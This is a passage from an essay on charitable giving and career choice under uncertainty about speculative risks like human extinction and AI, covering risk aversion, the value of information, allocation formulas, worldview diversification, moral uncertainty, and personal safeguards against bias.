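| Effect of the gift | Expected value | Value to the cautious donor |
|---|---|---|
| Long happy future more likely | +3 billion | +4.5 million |
| Long miserable future more likely | −1 billion | −1.5 billion |
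| Total | +2 billion | −1.5 billion |

The cautious donor should therefore keep her money, and on Pettigrew's figures it would be even better for her to support a foundation that works for a peaceful extinction. He suggests that less cautious people may have to agree. He thinks a climber roped to seven others should turn back if some of them would rather do so, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to those who fear risk. Future generations will probably include many people who fear risk.

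Pettigrew doesn't recommend extinction. He hopes the argument fails, but isn't satisfied that he has found the mistake. He considers, for instance, giving the happy future extra value for its art and science. By the figures above, the extra value would have to make that future more than 300 times as good before the cautious donor would give to the fund.

Pettigrew's probabilities seem more open to objection. On his figures, one gift lowers the chance of extinction by less than a millionth in relative terms but raises the chance of a long miserable future by a tenth. If instead the gift only prevents extinction, and the other three futures become more likely in proportion to their present chances, the good and bad long futures cancel almost exactly. The choice then depends on the middling future, and even the cautious donor should give. Pettigrew could answer that some safety work does create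 new dangers, but then his argument depends on how often it does, which is the same question about h that every donor faces.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object to other steps. They think the climber should turn back because she shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. This reason doesn't require giving cautious people special weight. They also imagine a woman who could have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The first child would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up cautious, while the second would have a satisfactory life and grow up to love risk. If the woman must follow the attitude of the child she has, each choice is wrong once she has made it. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long run future*, similarly argues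 that no known way of combining people's attitudes gives acceptable results when our choices affect who will exist.

Their most practical reply is that someone who fears a long miserable future should try to prevent the misery, for example by opposing permanent dictatorship or factory farming. Hardly anyone would agree to voluntary extinction, so people who tried to bring it about would probably have to use violence, which could make a miserable future more likely. This seems to me enough to defeat the practical conclusion.

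The argument still gives the woman a reason to prefer projects that would make the future better as well as longer.

### When to find out more

In the example where h is 0.9 in 10,000, the project is worth half a life and the nets are worth one. But that half may be an average. Suppose the project is equally likely to save five lives or to cause four deaths. If the woman could learn which, she would fund it only in the good case, where it saves four more lives than the nets. That case has a 50% chance, so knowing is worth two lives to her on average. At $5,500 a life, that is $11,000, twice the gift.

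Real studies make mistakes, and they lose value quickly as they become less reliable.

| How often the study is right | Lives the project saves if the study favours it | What the study is worth, in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 55% | 0.95 | 0 |

The last study is informative, but it is worth nothing to her because she would buy the nets whatever the result. Research is worth paying for only if some result would change the decision. Forecasts of extinction often wouldn't change a small donor's decision, since it may depend much more on q and h.

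A study is also worth more when it guides more money. One that is right 80% of the time is worth about $6,000 to someone who gives $5,500, and about $6 million to a foundation that gives $5.5 million to projects of the same kind. Large funders therefore have good reason to pay for such studies and publish them.

The harm from delaying a project to study it further can outweigh the benefit of what is learned. In the first example, with no risk of backfiring, the project saves five lives. If starting a year later would reduce its effect by a tenth, the findings of a year-long study would have to save more than half a life to justify the delay. Some research is itself dangerous, as the work on viruses shows. When a danger may arrive before the results do, a modest effort now can be better than a well-informed one that comes too late.

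Preventing extinction gives people time to learn whether their future is likely to be good. Surprisingly for a theory of caution, Buchak's theory may require a cautious donor to turn this down. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets that have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias. Someone cautious enough would rather have no civilisation on either. If humanity waits, it has an even chance of developing the means to prevent civilisation on the other planet. With utopia worth 100 and dystopia −100, ending our own civilisation at once scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. Waiting scores lower because it adds a middling outcome, no civilisation on either planet, which in this theory takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is reason enough to reject the theory.

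The woman's $2,000 is too little to commission a study, but before she gives it, she can write to the group and ask what finding would make it abandon its project and whether anyone is looking for such a finding.

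## How to divide money and careers under doubt

Comparing the losses from a false alarm with those from a neglected danger can show where the next dollar should go, but not how much a foundation, or all donors together, should spend on each cause, because the first million dollars in a field usually does more good than the hundredth million.

Suppose donors divide a fixed budget between a speculative cause and an established one. Returns in both are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, a the productivity of the speculative cause if it is, and b the productivity of the established cause. If the speculative cause gets a share x of the budget, the expected good is

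p × a × ln(x) + b × ln(1 − x),

plus a constant. One more dollar does good in proportion to pa/x in the speculative cause and b/(1 − x) in the established one. Donors should move money towards the higher figure until the two are equal, which happens when

x = pa/(pa + b).

If *p* is 10%, *a* is 20 and *b* is 1, the speculative cause should get 2/3 of the budget, even though there is a 90% chance that the danger is imaginary. The figure for *a* has to include the chance that the work succeeds, so *a* would be close to zero for a real danger that nobody knows how to reduce.

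| Chance that the danger is real | Best share for the speculative cause |
|---|---|
| 10% | 67% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The speculative cause's share falls gradually as doubt grows, but a large error in p still does a lot of harm. If donors have talked themselves into believing that p is 10% when the right figure is 1%, they give the speculative cause 67% of the money instead of 17%. On this model, the mistake loses as much good as cutting the established cause's correct budget by about 47%.

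With logarithmic returns, dividing money in proportion to each cause's expected value does more good than the rule people sometimes suggest, which is to divide it in proportion to the chance that each cause is the best one. Suppose two long shots have the same expected value, but one is ten times as likely to succeed and has a prize a tenth as large. The suggested rule would give the likelier one about 91% of the money. An even split does more good, because the best division depends only on the probability of success multiplied by the size of the prize.

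Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that returns are roughly logarithmic in any field with many different problems, because people solve the easier ones first. The rate of American drug approvals, for example, has stayed fairly steady while research spending has grown exponentially. He expects the rule to fail in very new fields, where returns may be higher. Extinction prevention may be such a field. The next table keeps p at 10%, a at 20 and b at 1, and varies how the good done in both causes grows with money.

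| Effect of more money | Best share for the speculative cause |
|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same amount of good | 67% |
| Ten times the money does twice the good | 73% |
| Four times the money does twice the good | 80% |
| Twice the money does twice the good | 100% |

The formula doesn't prevent fanaticism. If a cause has one chance in a trillion of being real, but its value a is a thousand trillion, the formula gives it a 99.9% share. Diminishing returns limit how much money a cause can use well, but they don't make an unsupported estimate of its value more believable.

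### Why a small donor should usually pick one cause

The formula applies to everyone's combined spending, so the woman with $2,000 should not use it to split her own gift into about $1,333 for extinction prevention and $667 for nets. Suppose the right split is two to one in favor of extinction prevention, and donors already spend $50 million on each cause. The next dollar then does twice as much good in extinction prevention as in nets. Even after she gives it all $2,000, the next dollar there still does 1.99992 times as much good, so none of her money should go to nets. If donors already spent $80 million on extinction prevention and $20 million on nets, the next dollar would do twice as much good in nets, and she should give everything to them.

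The economist Steven Landsburg (1997) made this argument in *Giving your all* with two American charities: CARE, which fights hunger, and the American Cancer Society. A donor who gives her first $100 to CARE has judged that it will do more good there. Her gift hardly changes the amount of hunger in the world, so her next $100 should go to CARE for the same reason. The conclusion holds if her gifts are small compared with the charities' budgets and she cares only about the people they help.

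Investors spread their money to protect themselves in case one company fails. A donor who spreads hers to avoid the risk of doing no good is also protecting herself, rather than the people she wants to help. In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) argues that we should reject this caution when we choose for others. He accepts that there can be good reasons to support several charities, but thinks the most persuasive ones apply to large grant-makers.

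Size is the clearest exception. *Philanthropic diversification* points out that a very large gift, or a gift to a very small charity, can use up the best opportunities before the money runs out. If the woman's group needs $1,200 for a particular study and has no good use for more, she should give it that much and send the rest elsewhere. Some organisations also gain political influence by having more members, so a small subscription can help them more than the money alone would.

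In *On giving to charity*, the financial journalist Felix Salmon objects that Landsburg treats total giving as fixed. Someone who has promised to give to only one charity may turn down a friend's appeal and spend the money on herself. The objection is fair if Landsburg's argument is taken as practical advice, but it doesn't apply to $2,000 she has already set aside for charity.

Causes can also depend on each other. For example, work that makes the future longer is worth more if the future is good, and work that makes the future better is worth more if there is a future. *When causes multiply* shows that money should then be divided in proportion to each cause's elasticity, the percentage by which the total value rises when spending on that cause rises by 1%. With elasticities of 0.2 and 0.1, the causes should get two-thirds and one-third of the money. This rule too is for everybody's money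 combined, so a small donor still does the most good by giving her whole gift to whichever cause has less than its share.

Landsburg's argument is uncomfortable for a donor who doubts her own judgement, because a slight error about which cause is better redirects her whole gift. But if the two causes are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one loses very little, and if they are far apart, splitting the gift guarantees that half of it does much less good. She can protect herself better by checking her estimates than by dividing the money.

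### Worldview diversification

A foundation can give enough to one cause to lower the returns on further giving there. Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification*, explained why Open Philanthropy spread its money across causes that it couldn't confidently compare. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. One worldview might favour charities for the global poor, another farm animals, and another the prevention of global catastrophes. He thought a funder should put substantial money behind several worldviews if each was highly plausible and if spending everything on one would bring sharply diminishing returns.

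In his example, a funder faces ten worldviews. One is five times as good as each of the others, and ten times the money does only twice as much good. If a tenth of the budget does an amount of good X under one of the other nine, it does 5X under the best one. Putting the whole budget into the best one does 10X, while an even split does 5X + 9X = 14X. If the same returns hold at every scale, the funder can do more good, about 15.7X, by putting about 53% into the best worldview and dividing the rest evenly.

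He then supposes that the funder has made mistakes, so that one unknown worldview is really worth 1,000X and another is worth nothing. Splitting the money evenly is certain to fund the 1,000X worldview, and does about 1,011X of good on average. Funding only the worldview that looks best has a one in ten chance of picking the 1,000X one, and does about 208X of good on average.

These results hold only if the worldviews are roughly comparable in value. Without the hidden mistakes, putting everything into the best worldview beats an even split once it is more than nine times as good as the others. Believers in astronomical stakes think their cause is thousands or millions of times better, even after allowing for a 99% chance that they are wrong. Karnofsky resisted this by treating plausible worldviews as having similar expected value, all things considered, though he admitted that he found this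 kind of uncertainty hard to model formally. Someone who trusts the long calculation will think he has assumed his conclusion.

His other main argument doesn't require comparing the worldviews on one scale. People with different values might agree, before any of them knows who will become rich, that whoever does will put some money into each person's favourite cause. In his example, the rich person's cause loses half of what it could have had, while everybody else's gains a great deal. He also wanted the foundation to have experienced staff in several fields in case its views changed.

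Worldview diversification could divide money quite unevenly. In 2018 Open Philanthropy expected to recommend that at least half of its available money go to improving the long-term future and about a tenth to straightforward charity of the kind GiveWell recommends. Karnofsky didn't think the approach made sense for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

*Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* tests a simple version of this problem by simulation. Dividing money in proportion to the best guess of each cause's value came closer to the ideal division, on average, than two more sophisticated rules. The formula for logarithmic returns gives the same proportional division. But a division closer to the ideal may not do more good, since a small error in one cause may matter more than a large one in another.

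### Dividing resources between moral views

Some of the woman's doubt is about ethics, so she might know every relevant fact and still not know where to give. Suppose she has $10,000 to donate. On the earlier estimates, spending it on nets would save 2.5 lives. Spending it on extinction prevention would save 0.8 lives in expectation if only people alive today count, and a million if future people count equally.

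The best-known proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for an option according to a given theory. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives the example of a small lie to avoid some social awkwardness. A person has a credence of one-third in Kant's ethics, which forbids the lie, and two-thirds in utilitarianism, which slightly favours it. Honesty scores 10 and lying −100 under Kant's ethics, while honesty scores 1 and lying 2 under utilitarianism. The weighted average is 4 for honesty and −32 for lying, so she should tell the truth, even though she thinks Kant's ethics is probably false.

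This seems sensible when the credences are one-third and two-thirds. But the same method would send the woman's $10,000 to extinction prevention if she thought the view that future people count equally had more than about a 1 in 590,000 chance of being right. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) shows the same result with a theory that forbids certain acts. In its example, a firefighting robot can save one person it has seen, or try to reach a room where four people may be trapped. The robot has a credence of 99% in utilitarianism, which favours trying to reach the four. Its credence in the other theory is only 1%, but that theory's scores are thousands of times larger, so they determine the robot's choice.

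Szabo and colleagues propose ranking options by their median score instead, or removing extreme scores before averaging. The median prevents a theory with 1% credence from dominating, but it doesn't account for the size of the stakes. An option could win because it is slightly better under a theory with 51% credence, even if it is catastrophic under a theory with 49% credence.

Baker argues that adopting a moral theory with a ceiling on value doesn't avoid the problem, because a person who is honestly uncertain can't rule out every theory without a ceiling, and those theories will dominate the average. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, accepts this and concludes that uncertain people should mostly behave like fanatics. He says that 10 billion units of value if value is unlimited are surely better than 50,000 units if it is limited, and that a one-in-a-googol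 chance of infinite value if value is unlimited is better still. So by transitivity, the tiny chance is better than the 50,000 units.

Whether something on one moral view is better than something else on another can depend on the unit chosen. Bentham's Bulldog said such judgements were all he needed when a commenter objected that value can't be counted like apples. Suppose Open Philanthropy gives equal credence to the view that a chicken matters 1% as much as a human and to the view that it doesn't matter at all. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, and since helping hens is very cheap, animal charities come out as the better use of money. Measured in chicken lives, a human is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so the average is astronomical too, and human charities do.

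The woman can use a moral parliament instead of averaging. She imagines delegates for each moral view, in numbers proportional to her credence in it, and lets them vote or bargain. The *Moral Parliament Tool*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lets donors do this on a computer, with delegates for different worldviews deciding how to divide a budget. The organisation's *Metanormative Methods* compares voting and bargaining with other methods, including "My Favorite Theory", which follows only the view a person finds most credible.

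The choice of method can matter more than the credences. The table assumes she gives 10% credence to the view that future people count equally and 90% to the view that only people alive today count.

| Method | To extinction prevention | To nets |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | $10,000 | $0 |
| Follow the favourite theory | $0 | $10,000 |
| Let the delegates decide by majority vote | $0 | $10,000 |
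| Give each delegate an equal share to spend | $1,000 | $9,000 |

Bargaining doesn't lead to a single answer here. The delegates for future people might win more than $1,000 by giving way on another decision that matters more to the majority.

Rethink Priorities' published results are only illustrations. In one, shrimp charities won under two voting systems that let delegates rank their options. The team called the example a proof of concept and said it depended on contentious assumptions, including the probability that each species can feel anything.

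In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which aims to put each dollar where it will do the most good across several causes. It says its models allow for uncertainty about moral weights, attitudes to risk, the value of later benefits, and AI. It also released the Donor Compass, a tool that lets people enter their own views. A commenter on the announcement worried that half the research team had been strong advocates for animal welfare, while nobody seemed to have a special interest in global health. The commenter had asked an AI model to classify the researchers' interests, which is weak evidence of bias. But the concern is reasonable, since a parliament reflects the judgement of whoever appoints its delegates. The woman should choose her method and write down her credences before she sees which charity wins.

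### Why a career is harder to divide

Landsburg's argument seems to apply to working hours as well as dollars, since one person's work is small compared with the total in most fields. *The one charity theorem* extends it this way, but notes that a person's own interests are much more likely to interfere when she gives time. Unlike a $2,000 donation, which is worth the same to a charity whoever sends it, a year of work varies in value with who does it, and it changes her skills, friends and later opportunities.

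A community can spread its people across several causes, even though most individuals can't usefully split their own careers. Suppose it needs one person in public health and one in AI safety. One candidate would do 10 units of good in public health and 5 in AI safety, while the other would do 6 in either. If the first goes into public health and the second into AI safety, they do 16 units in total. If they swap, they do 11. The first candidate should therefore choose public health even if she considers AI the more important problem, because the community can send someone else to work on AI.

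This works only if people know what others are doing. If a hundred people read that a field needs ten more researchers and each decides alone, the field may get a hundred. A newcomer should find out what employers still lack, because others who read about the shortage may have already helped to end it.

She should also ask who would take the job if she didn't. Suppose she would do 100 units of good in it, and the next candidate would do 90. In the jobs they would otherwise take, she would do 30 and the other candidate 15. If she takes the job, the total is 100 + 15 = 115, and if she doesn't, it is 90 + 30 = 120. So an important job can be a poor choice for someone who is slightly better at it than the next candidate but much better at something else.

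80,000 Hours has long treated personal fit as a multiplier on a job's other advantages, and advises people against jobs they would be bad at, however important the problem. If work in one cause is worth twice as much as equally skilled work in another, but a person would be only 40% as good at it, her work in the first cause would be worth 0.8 times as much as her work in the second. Fit can reverse a ratio of two to one, but not one of 400,000 to one. If she accepts the astronomical estimates, her talents will therefore hardly affect her choice of cause, which is another reason to examine those estimates before acting on them.

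Some skills are useful whether or not the danger is real. A specialist in infectious disease can work on ordinary epidemics even if an extinction-level pandemic never threatens, and a good statistician can work almost anywhere. Suppose specialised training is worth 10 if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't, while general training is worth 6 if the danger is real and 4 if it isn't. General training is then better unless the danger is more than 50% likely to be real. Lewis's warning about surprising convergence applies here too, because someone who wants to keep her present job can easily convince herself that it builds flexible skills.

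A one-year trial takes up 2.5% of a forty-year career and shows her how well the work suits her. If the trial has a 10% chance of revealing work in which she would do 50% more good for the remaining 39 years, its expected gain is 0.1 × 0.5 × 39, or about two years' worth of good. That is more than the one year she loses if she produces nothing during the trial.

Short timelines weaken the case for flexibility, because someone who thinks the decisive years will come before 2030 can't spend a decade learning skills that might be useful later. But people also use urgency as an excuse not to check their beliefs. Someone who thinks there is no time for a trial can at least spend a week talking to people who have left the field.

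### Living with a danger that may not arrive

The woman has to decide separately how to prepare for her own future and how to help others, and a high estimate of risk doesn't settle either decision. Whether to save for old age depends on how likely she is to live that long, and whether to work on AI safety depends on how much her work would change the outcome.

One forum writer who works indirectly on AI safety argued that people shouldn't alter their life plans much because of AI. The writer divided Ord's 10% estimate for this century by five, because confident long-range predictions often fail. The resulting 2% is comparable to an American's lifetime risk of dying in a car crash, which the writer put at about 1%. It is much lower than the 14% risk of dying from cancer, and parents have children despite knowing about such risks.

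The comparison is useful for someone who has moved from "this might happen" to "we are doomed". But a commenter noticed that the essay mostly argues that the risk is low, not that a high risk would leave plans unchanged. The factor of five is also a personal habit, not a measured correction. The writer admitted that the danger felt greater at three in the morning, after two hours of reading about it online, than on a pleasant day after coffee. People should probably avoid making irreversible decisions in either mood.

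Mowshowitz thinks that AI is very likely to destroy everything of value if people build it soon, but he still tells worried readers to save money, have children if they want them, and avoid large debts other than a mortgage. His reasons are mostly practical. The disaster may come later than people expect, or never, and a loan due in 2033 will have to be repaid if it hasn't happened by then. Living as if there were no future also stops being enjoyable after a few weeks or months.

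He recalls people who stopped preparing for an ordinary future because they expected the world to change soon, and he thinks they had largely picked up the belief from one another. He considers it a bad idea to give up one's fallback options just to satisfy critics who ask why a believer hasn't. Someone who says the danger is uncertain has good reasons to keep a pension, and keeping one isn't evidence of hypocrisy.

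He is less reassuring about careers, warning that people who go into AI to make it safer usually end up making it more powerful. If he is right, a safety career may backfire as a donation can, so the woman would need to look beyond the job title and find out what she would be working on.

### Whether high stakes can require everything

Most people think they may give their own lives and projects extra weight. Philosophers call this a personal prerogative. Greaves and MacAskill argue that it becomes less important as the stakes rise. In outline, their stakes-sensitivity argument runs as follows:

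- When the stakes are very high, no serious moral prohibition applies, and the personal cost is comparatively small, a person ought to choose one of the best options.
- Some of the most important decisions people face today, such as where to give money or which career to pursue, meet these conditions.
- The best options in those decisions are the ones that do most for the far future.

It follows that even non-utilitarians ought to choose those options. Ordinary morality gives some support to the first step. In wartime, people accept duties they would find outrageous in peacetime. Someone may refuse to ruin an expensive suit for a stranger's minor convenience, but may not refuse if ruining it would save the stranger's life.

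Greaves and MacAskill's argument doesn't justify lying or stealing for the cause, since it covers only decisions where no serious prohibition applies. It also leaves room for other duties, because it requires personal interests to yield to high stakes but doesn't require every obligation to yield. A woman who has promised to care for her father can't cancel the promise by pointing to 10¹⁶ future people, unless promises also give way whenever the stakes are high enough.

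One objection is that there may be a limit on how much morality can demand of anyone. Greaves and MacAskill can reply that most well-off people are nowhere near any plausible limit. That seems right for a $2,000 gift, but less so for forty years of work that makes someone miserable. They also require the personal sacrifice to be comparatively small, which is harder to satisfy as the sacrifice grows unless the stakes grow too.

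Other critics reject adding up many people's small claims to outweigh one person's large claim. A child without a bed net could lose her whole life, whereas reducing extinction risk gives each future person only a minuscule chance of existing or living well. If claims are compared one by one, the child's comes first, however many future people there are. But this view also makes it hard to justify ordinary public health measures such as vaccination programmes, which may give each person only a small benefit.

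The doubt about evidence is more damaging than either of these objections. The $10,000 gift saves a million lives on Bostrom's figure, but only five if the risk stays at 20% per century. Only the first figure puts the stakes far above those of ordinary charity. If the woman is obliged to give up her career because of that figure, the heaviest demand on her rests on the estimate with the least support. In war, by contrast, citizens can see the enemy and usually know which kinds of work help.

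A narrower duty is easier to defend. As *Doing Good and Doing the Best* (2018) explains, some philosophers think people may be free not to give at all, but once they have decided to give a certain amount, they ought to give it where it does more good. On this view, the woman must choose carefully what to do with the $2,000 she has set aside, but she doesn't have to commit the rest of her income or her working life.

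### Protecting the decision from oneself

Believing that a sacrifice is obligatory makes it harder to notice when it is pointless. The woman may need safeguards that still work after she has joined the field and made friends there. Some of these safeguards have much stronger evidence than others.

The first is to write down, before starting, what would make her leave. The mock trial and Tetlock's experiment on accountability support this indirectly, since timing affected bias in both. In 2006, the psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 94 tests of "if-then" plans and found that the plans helped people carry out their intentions. Most of those intentions were simpler than leaving a profession, and no experiment has tested written conditions for leaving a speculative cause.

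Her conditions for leaving should be things she can observe. "I will leave if AI turns out to be safe" is useless because it gives her no date and nothing to check. A better condition is "I will leave if, after two years, nobody outside our group has used our results." She should include conditions about the work as well as the danger, because her project could be useless even if the danger is real.

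Dated forecasts have better evidence behind them. In forecasting tournaments run by Tetlock and his colleagues, volunteers randomly assigned to about an hour of training were roughly 10% more accurate than the others over the following year. Those forecasts could be checked, though, and the skill may not extend to predicting extinction in 2100. The woman can forecast nearer events that her plans depend on, such as whether a safety method will work in a new system by next December. If only half of her 80% predictions come true, she learns that she was overconfident about those events, but not how likely extinction is.

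Critics outside her circle can help because they haven't made her choices. In an experiment Barry Staw published in 1976, business students put more money into a failing part of a company if they had chosen to fund it themselves than if someone else had. That suggests asking someone who had no part in the original decision to review it, though it doesn't show that the reviewer will persuade her. The two sides in the 2023 project hardly changed each other's views. She might do better to ask the critic only whether her written conditions have been met, which is an easier question than whether AI will kill everyone.

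Savings are often recommended, though there is little direct evidence that they help. Mowshowitz warns that people find it hard to admit a mistake when the consequences seem too dire, and having a year's expenses in the bank would plausibly make the consequences seem less dire. 80,000 Hours similarly suggests having a fallback plan in case everything else goes wrong. But some people with plenty of money never change their minds, and savings don't protect against losing friends or standing.

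People may also be too slow to leave even when they can afford to. The economist Steven Levitt invited people who couldn't decide on a major change, such as quitting a job, to toss a coin on a website for advice. Those whose toss favored the change were more likely to make it, and six months later they were happier on average than those whose toss favored staying put. The study covered only undecided volunteers, and it measured their happiness rather than how much good they did. Still, the result gives the woman a reason not to require overwhelming evidence before she leaves.

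She can start small in the career she hasn't yet chosen. She could take a one-year post, keep her professional licence, and give a friend who works on malaria a copy of her conditions and a date to ask her about them.
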